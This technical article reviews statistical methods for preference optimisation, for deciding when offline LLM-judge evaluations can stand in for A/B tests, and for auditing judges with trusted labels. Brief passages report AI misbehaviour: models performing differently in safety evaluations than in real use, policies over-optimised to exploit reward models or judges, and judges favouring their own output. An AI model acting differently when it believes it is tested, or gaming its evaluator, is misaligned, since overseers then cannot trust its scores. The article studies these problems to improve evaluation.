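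The 57% figure is the closest thing to a test of the correction, because both methods used the same reward model. But DRPO also maximises preference probability instead of average reward, so the correction may not explain the whole result. Training also clipped the weights at 2.5, which weakened the correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high variance may remain a problem when the policy moves far from its reference, and they didn't train larger models.

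### An auxiliary model to reduce variance

Several of the same researchers used a related correction earlier in the process, when fitting the reward model. Ye, Zhou and colleagues call it variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025). VRPO addresses a problem that arose with flipped labels: when no single set of scores can match all the comparisons, the best fit depends on which pairs the raters happened to see.

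VRPO uses a simple primary model, which will supply the reward, and a more flexible auxiliary model of preferences, which the developer trains beforehand. Let ℓ(Z) be the primary model's usual loss on a labelled pair, and let m be the loss that the auxiliary model expects for a pair, averaged over the two possible labels. The corrected loss is the average over labelled pairs of

ℓ(Z) − m(Y₁, Y₂) + E_p₀[m]

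The last term averages m over fresh pairs that the reference policy generates, which need no human labels. If the reference policy is right, the two added terms cancel on average, so a poor auxiliary model doesn't bias the fit. If the auxiliary model is good, subtracting m removes much of the variation from the particular pairs in the sample.

Ye and colleagues prove that this correction lowers the variance of the primary model's fitted parameters and reduces the expected shortfall of the resulting policy when the primary model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. If it can, the correction brings no such gain with large samples, because every mix of pairs then leads to the same fit.

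VRPO doesn't remove plug-in bias. With unlimited labels, the corrected and ordinary losses lead to the same misspecified reward model, and Ye and colleagues' bound contains the same term for the harm from misspecification under either loss. The correction makes the developer more likely to get the best reward model within the misspecified class.

The gains on the dialogue data were nevertheless large. GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in 77–81% of comparisons across five levels of sampling randomness. VRPO also used a different loss function, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because DPO did worse with that loss than with its own. The gains on Reddit summaries were modest, probably because the reference policy was wrong. Reduced variance may not fully explain VRPO's advantage, because VRPO also beat DPO in a movie-review test where the theory predicted no advantage.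 Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly in that test.

### Errors in the labels

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. The residual measures how far the reward model differs from the raters' labels, so any rater error remains in the corrected estimate. If raters in the two-response example approve of B 50% of the time because it sounds confident, when it deserves 40%, the corrected estimate converges to 0.52 instead of 0.44. A reward model that shared the raters' bias would have residuals of zero and would seem to need no correction.

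Randomly flipped labels do less damage in DRPO than in a Bradley-Terry fit. By the formula given earlier, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies every preference probability by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant. The average that DRPO maximises changes in the same way. Once the estimate has converged, this is equivalent to multiplying the optimisation strength β by 1 − 2ε. With 10% of labels flipped, DRPO produces the policy that clean labels would have produced at 80% of that strength.

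*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to labels from LLM judges, using a small human-labelled set to measure the judge's bias. Its method, debiased DPO (DDPO), calculates the DPO loss on many AI-labelled pairs, then subtracts the average of the AI-label loss minus the human-label loss on pairs that have both labels. The weights compare the policies that generated the two datasets, rather than the trained policy with the reference policy, so they don't grow during training. If both datasets came from the same model, every weight is 1.

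The bound for DDPO contains the term √(vν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is how often the judge disagrees with them. If the judge disagrees 10% of the time, each human label counts as about ten in this term. But the InstructGPT raters disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time, so it may be hard to get ν that low.

Xia and colleagues also debias IPO, calling the result DIPO. It has stronger guarantees than DDPO, but its weights, unlike DDPO's, depend on the trained policy, and they need clipping. In most tests, they imitated a biased judge by flipping 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. In two others, one language model served as the judge and another as the human. The table gives win rates at low sampling randomness for models trained on all the labels without debiasing, with debiasing, and with every label correct.

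| Method and task | Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DDPO, dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DDPO, dialogue | Weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| DIPO, summaries | Random flips | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| DIPO, summaries | Another model | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

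DDPO closed about 90% of the gap when the errors were random and 60% when a weaker model made them. Random errors don't favour any kind of response, so 60% is the better guide to what a developer could expect with a real judge. DIPO closed less than a third of the gap in both summary tests, despite its stronger theory.

The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the correct labels, which would show whether the AI labels were worth including. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a model in a study of image generators. The study used 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 pairs labelled by a vision-language model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an automatic preference score was 21.76 with the human labels alone, 21.71 after adding the AI labels without correction, and 21.91 with correction. Human labels for all 5,000 pairs gave 21.88.

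Another of their results makes these small differences harder to interpret. When they replaced the vision-language model with CLIP, an older image-text model that agreed with people only about half the time, the corrected score was 21.90. Labels at chance accuracy add no information about human preferences, so the correction should at best have matched the human-only score of 21.76. The extra 0.14 must come from something else, such as variation between training runs, and it is almost as large as the 0.15 gain with the vision-language model.

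Pham and colleagues also warn against letting a model label its own training data. If the model already fits the human-labelled pairs, its residuals on them shrink towards zero and the correction disappears, even though the model may still be wrong about other pairs. DRPO would lose its correction in the same way if its preference model had memorised its labels. A developer can avoid this by using a model trained on other data, or by splitting the human labels into parts and computing the correction on each part with a model that wasn't trained on it.

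## Spotify's test of when evaluations can replace user experiments

After training a new version, a developer has to decide whether to release it, usually by running an A/B test. The test gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, notes that teams building AI products would like to skip the A/B test because it often takes days or weeks, while offline evaluations, often graded by an LLM judge, take hours.

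According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, only about 12% of its A/B tests end with the company shipping a change that helped. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary measure, such as crash rate or session length, got worse, and no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. In an October 2026 technical paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Spotify's Schultzberg works out what a team would need to know to skip the A/B test and still limit the risk of harm.

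### Why each change counts as one data point

Developers usually validate an evaluation by checking that the judge agrees with people about individual answers, or that it ranks models as people do. Neither check shows whether a change that raises the evaluation score will also improve the outcome for users. To test that, a developer needs a record of past changes, such as new prompts or model swaps, with each change's effect on the evaluation score and on the user outcome in an A/B test. Each change is one data point, however many answers the judge graded. If the effects on the score predict the effects on the user outcome, the evaluation has what drug-trial researchers call trial-level surrogacy.

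Schultzberg proves that unit-level surrogacy is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. Imagine four equally common kinds of change. Within each A/B test, a user's outcome depends only on the score of the answer they received, plus unrelated noise, but the size and direction of that dependence differ between tests:

| Effect on score | Effect of one point of score on the outcome | Effect on outcome |
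|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Prentice's condition holds in every test, because two users with the same score have the same expected outcome whichever version they used. But half of the changes that raise the score do harm, whether they raise it by 1 or by 2, so the effect on the score doesn't predict the effect on the outcome.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose every change shifts the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, while individual scores and outcomes vary around those averages for unrelated reasons. The effect on the score then predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, with a trial-level R² of 1. But within a single test, adjusting for users' scores explains none of the treatment effect, so Prentice's condition fails.

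A team can't check the unit-level condition with an ordinary offline evaluation. The evaluation scores answers to stored prompts and the A/B test observes live users, so no unit has both measurements. The condition matters more when language models imitate the users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) shows that calibrating the imitated responses to real ones can recover the average effect on people, if a surrogacy condition and a comparability condition hold. In an example in Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, uncorrected responses made treatments look less than half as effective as they were.

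### How noise hides a useful evaluation

Schultzberg's running example is a customer support agent. The evaluation measures how often its replies resolve the customer's problem correctly. The online outcome is how often the problem stays resolved, with no transfer to a person and no further contact within seven days. Across past changes, the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on the evaluation and 0.3 on the outcome (variances of 4 and 0.09). The R² between the true effects on the evaluation and those on the outcome is 0.6.

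The team sees only estimates of these effects. The evaluation has a standard error of 1 point because it uses a limited number of prompts, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points. The reliability ratios are therefore 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for the evaluation and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for the A/B tests. Independent errors increase both variances but leave the covariance alone, so the R² that the team observes is

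0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team might well reject an evaluation that seems to explain only 24% of the variation in outcomes. More experiments with the same amount of noise wouldn't help, because the estimate would settle at 24%.

To correct it, the team subtracts the known noise variances from the observed variances. The squared covariance is 0.6 × 4 × 0.09 = 0.216, which gives

Uncorrected: 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

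Corrected: 0.216 / [(5 − 1) × (0.18 − 0.09)] = 0.60

The corrected estimate is right in the long run but can be well off for a single record of past changes. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measures, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13. The corrected estimate averaged 0.53, with a typical error of 0.17.

The correction is also valid only if the errors in the two measurements are independent. If a judge scores the same live sessions that supply the A/B test's outcome, a lucky sample can raise both measurements. In the support example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the corrected R² to 0.98. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, 2024) describes a similar problem at Netflix, where short-term measures are used in place of long-term ones. If the treatment effects are weak,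 the estimated covariance can be badly biased however many experiments there are.

A record that contains only promising changes can be just as misleading. Suppose the true effects have a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.6, the noise has a variance of 0.5, and the team ran A/B tests only on changes with above-average evaluation results. The evaluation results in the record then have a variance of about 0.55. Subtracting the noise variance leaves only 0.05, which is far too little, so the corrected R² comes out above 1. The usual fix is to set it to 1, which makes the evaluation look perfect. If the team knows the rule used to select the changes, it can correct for this with a method that models the selection.

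### When to ship, test or kill a change

Schultzberg's rule sets a limit on risk, such as 10%. Given a change's evaluation result, the team ships it without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is at most 10%, and drops it if the chance that it improves the outcome is at most 10%. The team runs an A/B test on every other change.

To calculate these chances, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects of changes follow a joint normal distribution. In the example, past changes raised the evaluation by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points on average. For a new change with an observed evaluation gain of x, the effect on the outcome then has

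mean = 0.05 + 0.093 (x − 0.5)

standard deviation = 0.216

The slope of 0.093 is the covariance, 0.465, divided by 5, the variance of the observed evaluation gains. For the risk to be 10%, the mean has to be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so the shipping threshold is

0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) / 0.093 = 2.94

| Observed evaluation gain | Expected effect on outcome | Chance of no improvement | Decision |
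|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | −0.32 | 93% | Kill |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% | Ship |
| 4 | 0.38 | 4% | Ship |

This is a version of Burzykowski and Buyse's surrogate threshold effect that also allows for noise in the new evaluation result. Without an A/B test, the team ships 14% of changes and drops the 6% that score below −3.02, but it still has to test the other 80%. It would be able to decide 43% of changes without a test if R² were 0.9, but only 3% if R² were 0.3. An evaluation therefore has to predict outcomes very well to save many experiments.

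A change that scores right at the threshold has a 10% risk of failing to help, but most shipped changes score well above it, so only about 5% fail on average. That average rises if teams keep revising a change and stop as soon as it passes, because shipped changes then cluster near the threshold.

Real teams also have to estimate the averages, variances and covariance from their records of past changes. In simulations with a risk limit of 5%, the share of shipped changes that didn't help averaged about 3%, but it exceeded the limit for 20% of records with 100 past changes and 6% of those with 400.

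### Judge errors that differ between versions

So far the errors in the evaluation have been random. An LLM judge can also make systematic errors, and their effect depends on whether the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity), and that 65% of the new version's replies are actually good, compared with 63% of the old version's. The last column shows the result if the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies.

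| Version | Good replies | Passed by an equally accurate judge | Passed by a judge less sensitive to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 63% | 58.55% | 58.55% |
| New | 65% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Difference | +2.0 | +1.7 | −0.25 |

If the evaluation is equally accurate on both versions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. If that factor is the same for every past change, it doesn't affect R². But if sensitivity is three points lower on the new version, the gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

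More data would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. In a similar case with a true gain of 1.6 points, the judge's scores show a loss 58% of the time with 1,000 prompts per version, and would show one about 99% of the time with 100,000.

Such an error is plausible because language models tend to favour their own writing when judging. Replacing the model behind a product could therefore change the judge's accuracy even if rewording a prompt would not. If a team knew only that sensitivity and specificity each differed by at most three points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2. People can label replies from both versions to measure the difference, but reducing the standard error on the difference in sensitivity to 1 point takes about 2,000 good replies from each version.

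Even a perfect judge wouldn't help if the versions behave differently in tests than with users. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what was being tested. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. If a new model misunderstands a test more often than the old one, its evaluation score could be lower even if it would do just as well with users.

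### Results from headlines and customer support

Schultzberg tried the full method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. The site randomly assigned readers to previews and recorded whether they clicked (*The Upworthy Research Archive*). Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) later warned in *Author Correction* that a caching problem had probably spoiled the randomisation in up to 7,004 of the 32,487 tests. Schultzberg used an exploratory part of the archive, dropped the tests from the affected period and those with too few views, and kept one headline change per test, leaving 183 changes.

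GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The reliability ratios were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise couldn't have hidden a strong relationship, yet the corrected R² was 0.023. The fitted shipping threshold was 134 points and the largest possible gain is 100, so all 183 changes required an A/B test under the rule.

However, the judge rated clarity, while the outcome was clicks, which Upworthy often won by withholding information. *When curiosity gaps backfire* gives an early example, in which the founders replaced a plain caption naming a video's speaker and topic with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". A judge asked to predict clicks might have done much better. The study therefore shows that the rule blocks shipping based on an irrelevant score, but it doesn't show how often a well-chosen evaluation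 would pass.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from the bank Nubank, which compared successive versions of a support agent with the original. Versions that reduced the failure rate more, as scored by LLM judges, also raised customer satisfaction more. The two best versions cut failures by about 20 to 25 points and raised the satisfaction score by 37. But Nubank had already used the judges to reject unpromising versions, and the versions combined new tools, new instructions and a new underlying model. Later versions also kept improvements from earlier ones, so they aren't independent data points. The results are decent evidence that large improvements show up in both measures, but weak evidence that Nubank could ship its next small change without a user experiment.

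A follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), compared judge scores from simulated and real conversations across four versions and found a correlation of 0.74. With only four points, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99. Both sets of scores came from LLM judges, so the comparison couldn't test whether the judges predicted satisfaction. Nubank uses the simulations to choose candidates and leaves the final decision to live A/B tests. Spotify took a similar view in December 2026, writing that AI currently looks more promising for making experiments efficient than for replacing them.

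### When past changes are a poor guide

The strongest assumption in Schultzberg's method is that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Mixing different kinds of change can break this assumption and make an evaluation look far better than it is. Suppose a team pools equal numbers of prompt changes and model swaps. Within each kind, effects on the evaluation and the outcome are unrelated and have a variance of 1. Prompt changes average −3 on both measures, and model swaps average +3. The pooled covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so R² is 81/100 = 0.81. R² is high only because model swaps tend to beat prompt changes, so the evaluation doesn't help the team choose between two prompts.

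In a more realistic simulation, R² was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for the two pooled. When a team applied the pooled rule to the second kind with a risk limit of 5%, 10.6% of the changes it shipped didn't help. A rule fitted to the second kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points, so the team would have A/B tested practically every change of that kind.

Schultzberg advises teams to define the kinds of change before looking at the results, and then to check that the relationship between score and outcome has the same slope for each kind and predicts outcomes for changes left out of the fit. These checks can miss groups that nobody has thought to separate. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of shipped changes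 failed to help, when the limit was 10%.

Using the rule also removes the evidence that could show it has stopped working. Once a team ships high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it no longer learns what those changes do to users. It tests only changes with middling scores, and the old relationship may still hold for those even after it fails for high-scoring ones.

Schultzberg simulated a product in which evaluation gains beyond 2 points suddenly began to make the outcome worse, as they might if developers had learned to raise the judge's scores. The team still shipped about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, but 31% of those shipped now failed to help. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs.

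The remedy is to audit a random sample of the changes that the team would otherwise ship untested, by running A/B tests on them. Auditing 40% of these changes detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of proposed changes. An audit needn't delay a release, because the team can ship the change to most users and keep a small group on the old version for comparison. In the support example, audited changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a clearly lower average is a warning.

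### What the same test would require of a reward model

Schultzberg's paper is about evaluating products, but its reasoning also applies to reward models. Each data point would be a training run, with the resulting changes in average learned reward and in human judgement.

Collecting the human judgements would be expensive. If people compare 1,000 pairs of responses from the old and new policies, the new policy's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If true win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability ratio is 0.78. With only 100 comparisons per run, it falls to 0.26. A record of 200 runs with 1,000 comparisons each would take 200,000 human judgements, and training would add to the cost. By comparison, the study of heart reactions at Meta had ten versions.

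The runs would also have to resemble the next run to be evaluated. Reward may relate to human judgement differently across runs that vary in training data than across runs that vary in optimisation strength, and pooling the two groups could produce a high R² that doesn't hold within either group.

A more basic problem is that Schultzberg's rule assumes a straight-line relationship, so a larger gain in score counts as safer. Under overoptimisation, the runs with the largest gains in learned reward can be the worst. If past runs were only lightly optimised, they might show a steady upward line, and a developer following the rule would then approve a heavily optimised policy with great confidence. To avoid this, the developer would need runs at many optimisation strengths, including some past the point where people start to judge the policy worse, and a model of the relationship that can turn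 downwards.

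## Auditing an AI judge with a small sample of trusted labels

A team with no record of past A/B tests can still check a judge on the outputs it will score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a method in which a cheap LLM judge scores every response and a trusted labeller, such as an expert, scores a small random sample. The team uses the labels to learn how to convert judge scores into expected labels, and to test whether that conversion still works for a new policy.

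### Calibrating the judge

An expert might give a different score to a response that the judge scores 80 out of 100, so calibration replaces each judge score with the average label of responses with that score. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which assumes only that the expected label never falls as the judge score rises. It sorts the labelled responses by judge score and, wherever the labels fall as the score rises, replaces the neighbouring labels with their average. If four responses with rising judge scores have labels of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, their calibrated scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the overall average stays at 0.525.

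Isotonic regression on the judge's score alone can't correct a judge that overrates long answers, because it never reverses the judge's ranking. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend fitting a smooth function of judge score and response length, and then applying isotonic regression to the result.

The developer fits the calibration curve on responses from a base policy and applies it to a new policy's responses to the same prompts. For the audit, the labeller scores a random sample of the new policy's responses, and the developer tests whether the mean residual, the label minus the calibrated score, is zero. If it isn't, the developer recalibrates with labels from the new policy or stops relying on the judge to estimate that policy's average score.

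### What the audit tests

Let s be the judge score, f(s) the calibrated score and h the trusted label. For a new policy p,

E_p[h] − E_p[f(s)] = E_p[h − f(s)]

This is the plug-in bias described earlier, with the sign reversed. The calibrated average is correct if and only if the mean residual is zero, regardless of the judge's other errors.

Prentice's condition demands more, since responses with the same score must have the same expected label whichever policy wrote them. Suppose the calibrated scores are exactly right for the base policy, but the new policy's responses look like this:

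| Calibrated score | Share of responses | Average label | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Average: 0.6 | | 0.6 | 0 |

The new policy violates Prentice's condition at both scores, but its calibrated average is still correct. Ranking two policies requires even less than getting each average right, because any mean residual they share cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

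A judge's errors can cancel out when results are pooled across subjects, just as they can across scores. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports that several judges looked reasonably well calibrated with all subjects pooled, but pooling can hide large errors in individual subjects. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter audit that checks the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range.

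### Why a change in quality can fail the audit

A new policy can fail the audit even if the judge doesn't favour any kind of response. Suppose the judge score is the true quality plus classical error, both normally distributed, with a reliability ratio of λ. If the base policy's average quality is μ₀, calibration pulls every score towards it:

f(s) = μ₀ + λ(s − μ₀)

For a new policy with average quality μ₁, the calibrated average is then μ₀ + λ(μ₁ − μ₀), and the mean residual is (1 − λ)(μ₁ − μ₀). With a reliability of λ = 0.6, a true improvement of 0.10 appears as only 0.06.

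Landesberg and Narayan found a bias of this kind on 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. People had preferred response A in about half of the pairs. When the calibration sample instead contained 30% or 70% wins for A, the estimates were off by −0.14 and +0.14 respectively.

Their test on code fits the same explanation. Unit tests supplied the labels, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The researchers calibrated it on programs by the larger GPT-4o, 87.4% of which worked. Programs written by GPT-4o-mini then failed the audit with a mean residual of −0.065, which Landesberg and Narayan attribute to the judge grading its own output. But 80.9% of those programs worked, so the residual means the calibrated judge had estimated a success rate of 87.4%, the same as the base policy's. For a set of deliberately buggy programs, it estimated 84% when only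 56% worked. A judge that could barely tell working code from broken code would produce both results without favouring its own output. The two policies that passed the audit had almost the same success rate as the base policy, so they hardly tested the calibration.

For yes-or-no judgements, an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, avoids the pull towards the base policy:

share of good responses = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

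With the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity from the customer support example, the formula corrects a pass rate of 58.55% to the true 63%. On the Arena pairs, it stayed accurate when the balance of the calibration sample changed. But when the samples matched, its typical error was 0.061, compared with 0.004 for the calibrated scores.

The formula also fails if the judge's error rates differ between policies. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AI agents doing tasks on the web, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, using the same error rates for every agent left a bias of up to 0.245 and never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. Labelling a random sample of each agent's runs kept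 the bias below 0.003.

### Correcting the average

The labels from the new policy can also correct its average:

estimate = mean of f(s) over all responses + mean of h − f(s) over labelled responses

If the calibrated scores average 0.72 and the mean residual is −0.04, the estimate is 0.68. This resembles the doubly robust estimate used in training, but any weights now correct for which responses the developer labelled, not which policy wrote them. A developer who picks the sample at random knows those weights exactly, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the developer doesn't have to know how the judge fails, as long as the sample is random and the labels are good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) found that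 intervals based on random audits stayed valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for predictions from any machine-learning model, building on an estimator from survey sampling. With n labelled responses and N others that only the judge has scored, the 95% interval for the average is

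estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²_residual/n + σ²_f/N)

Labels alone would give a margin of error of 1.96 σ_h/√n. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 for the labels (σ_h), 0.20 for the calibrated scores and 0.15 for the residuals. With 100 labels and 5,000 judged responses, the margin is 0.030, compared with 0.049 from the labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 270 labels.

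A poor judge could make the interval wider than using labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to prevent this by multiplying the judge's predictions by the same factor in both terms of the estimate. Any fixed factor leaves the estimate unbiased, and a suitable one keeps its variance no larger than that of the labels alone. However, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half. Developers of the most capable models may not have a judge more accurate than the model being evaluated.

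### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

The basic form of prediction-powered inference assumes the prediction rule comes from data other than the labelled sample. Landesberg and Narayan use the same labels to fit their curve and to get the residuals, so they calculate each prompt's residual from a curve fitted without that prompt.

The calibration curve is also uncertain, because a different sample of labels would have produced a different curve. A confidence interval that treats the curve as fixed includes only the variation among the judged responses. In one test with 1,000 responses, 5% of them labelled, uncertainty in the curve accounted for about 90% of the variance, so leaving it out would make the interval about a third as wide as it should be.

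The remedy is to resample the prompts 2,000 times, refit the curve each time, and see how much the corrected estimate varies. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average.

| Responses labelled | Curve treated as fixed | Calibration variance added | Resampling with corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 42% | 84% | 97% |
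| 50% | 56% | 87% | 97% |

The uncorrected estimate is also biased, so adding the missing variance isn't enough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that with very small samples, even corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable.

### Five policies and 4,961 prompts

The coverage figures come from the study's main benchmark, which used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Landesberg and Narayan compared a base policy, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, with a clone that differed only in its random seed, a version with an unusual system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a policy told to confuse and mislead users. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the cost, was the trusted labeller. GPT-5 scored every response, so they could compare each estimate with the full average.

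In 50 repetitions, intervals around the raw judge averages never contained the true value. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also found 0% coverage with a biased judge. The corrected intervals had about 95% coverage, excluding the unhelpful policy, for which the calibration failed.

The next table shows how often each method ranked a pair of policies correctly, averaged over different numbers of prompts and labels.

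| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% |
| Calibrated scores | 91.8% |
| Calibrated scores, with response length | 94.4% |
| Reweighted logs | 38.3% |
| Reweighted logs, smoothed weights | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights, with response length | 94.1% |

Calibration improved the averages more than the ranking, which the raw judge already got mostly right. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy, which should be easy to rank last. With all the prompts and 5% of the labels, the calibrated method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

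The clone, the larger model and the version with the unusual prompt passed the audit. The unhelpful policy had a mean residual of −0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale, so its calibrated average was far too high.

Reweighting the base policy's logged responses, which avoids running the new policy, did worse than guessing. For every policy except the clone, which used the same model and prompt as the base policy, the raw weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was less than 1% of the number of logged responses. Smoothing the weights raised this to over 80%, but it couldn't supply responses that the base policy hadn't written. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what these policies typically write. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. The clone's effective sample size should have been 100% of the logged responses, but it was only 26%. Landesberg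 and Narayan couldn't separate the effects of poor coverage from those of unreliable probabilities. By their formula, poor coverage alone would only about double the standard error for the larger model, so the other causes may matter more.

The doubly robust estimator's reweighted correction added mostly noise, so the estimator relied on the same calibrated scores as the direct method. The researchers had expected it to perform best because it combines fresh responses with the logs. With raw weights, it ranked only 78% of pairs correctly. Developers who can run the new policy have little reason to reweight old responses, because generating new ones costs little compared with labelling them.

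The trusted labels in this benchmark came from a model that received the same grading instructions as the judge. If both models overrate a confident tone, the residuals won't show it. The researchers call the benchmark "a model-reference study, not human validation" in the current notes for their software, *CJE*. They also describe a single retrospective test that used physicians' grades of medical answers as the trusted labels. Two judges were overconfident by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points, and calibration with 5% of the labels brought the estimates within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the physicians' grades.

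### How many labels an audit needs

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each policy. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean residual from 100 labels has a standard error of 0.3/√100 = 0.03. A true bias of 0.03 is then only one standard error from zero, and a test at the 5% level would detect it just 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.3 / 0.03]² ≈ 800 labels

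| Labels | Standard error | Bias detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.06 |
| 800 | 0.011 | 0.03 |

Sample sizes in the recommended range are easily large enough to detect a bias of 0.31, but they would often miss a smaller bias that could still reverse a close comparison. Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that the bias is negligible. If the mean residual from 100 labels is exactly zero, the 95% interval for the bias runs from −0.06 to 0.06. Even if the true bias is zero, a developer needs about 860 labels for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.03. The software can now return an "inconclusive" result, and it marks a reused calibration as unchecked until someone audits it.

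At the benchmark's prices, 800 GPT-5 labels cost less than $2, while the same number from an expert paid $5 a label would cost $4,000. Audits reduce the savings from using a judge. Evaluating all five policies cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything. Adding 800 audit labels for each of the four new policies would bring the total to about $11, so the method would cost about a fifth as much as labelling everything, instead of about a fourteenth.

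### When the judge also supplies the training signal

If a developer trains on the judge's scores, every checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training) is a new policy to audit. Auditing twenty checkpoints with 800 labels each would take 16,000 labels. Even if the calibration held throughout, testing each checkpoint at the 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering that chance to 5% without losing statistical power would take about 1,500 labels per checkpoint.

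Checking the results as labels arrive makes it more likely that an interval will miss the true value at some point. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of these audits. They also give a wider interval that allows for repeated checks, and it did so in 99.5% of audits. But this wider interval assumes that the agent stays the same, so auditors can't use it to track a policy during training.

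Calibration can survive training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct, then checked all 25,600 answers per run against an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The policy was small, though, and a more capable one might find errors in the judge that this one didn't.

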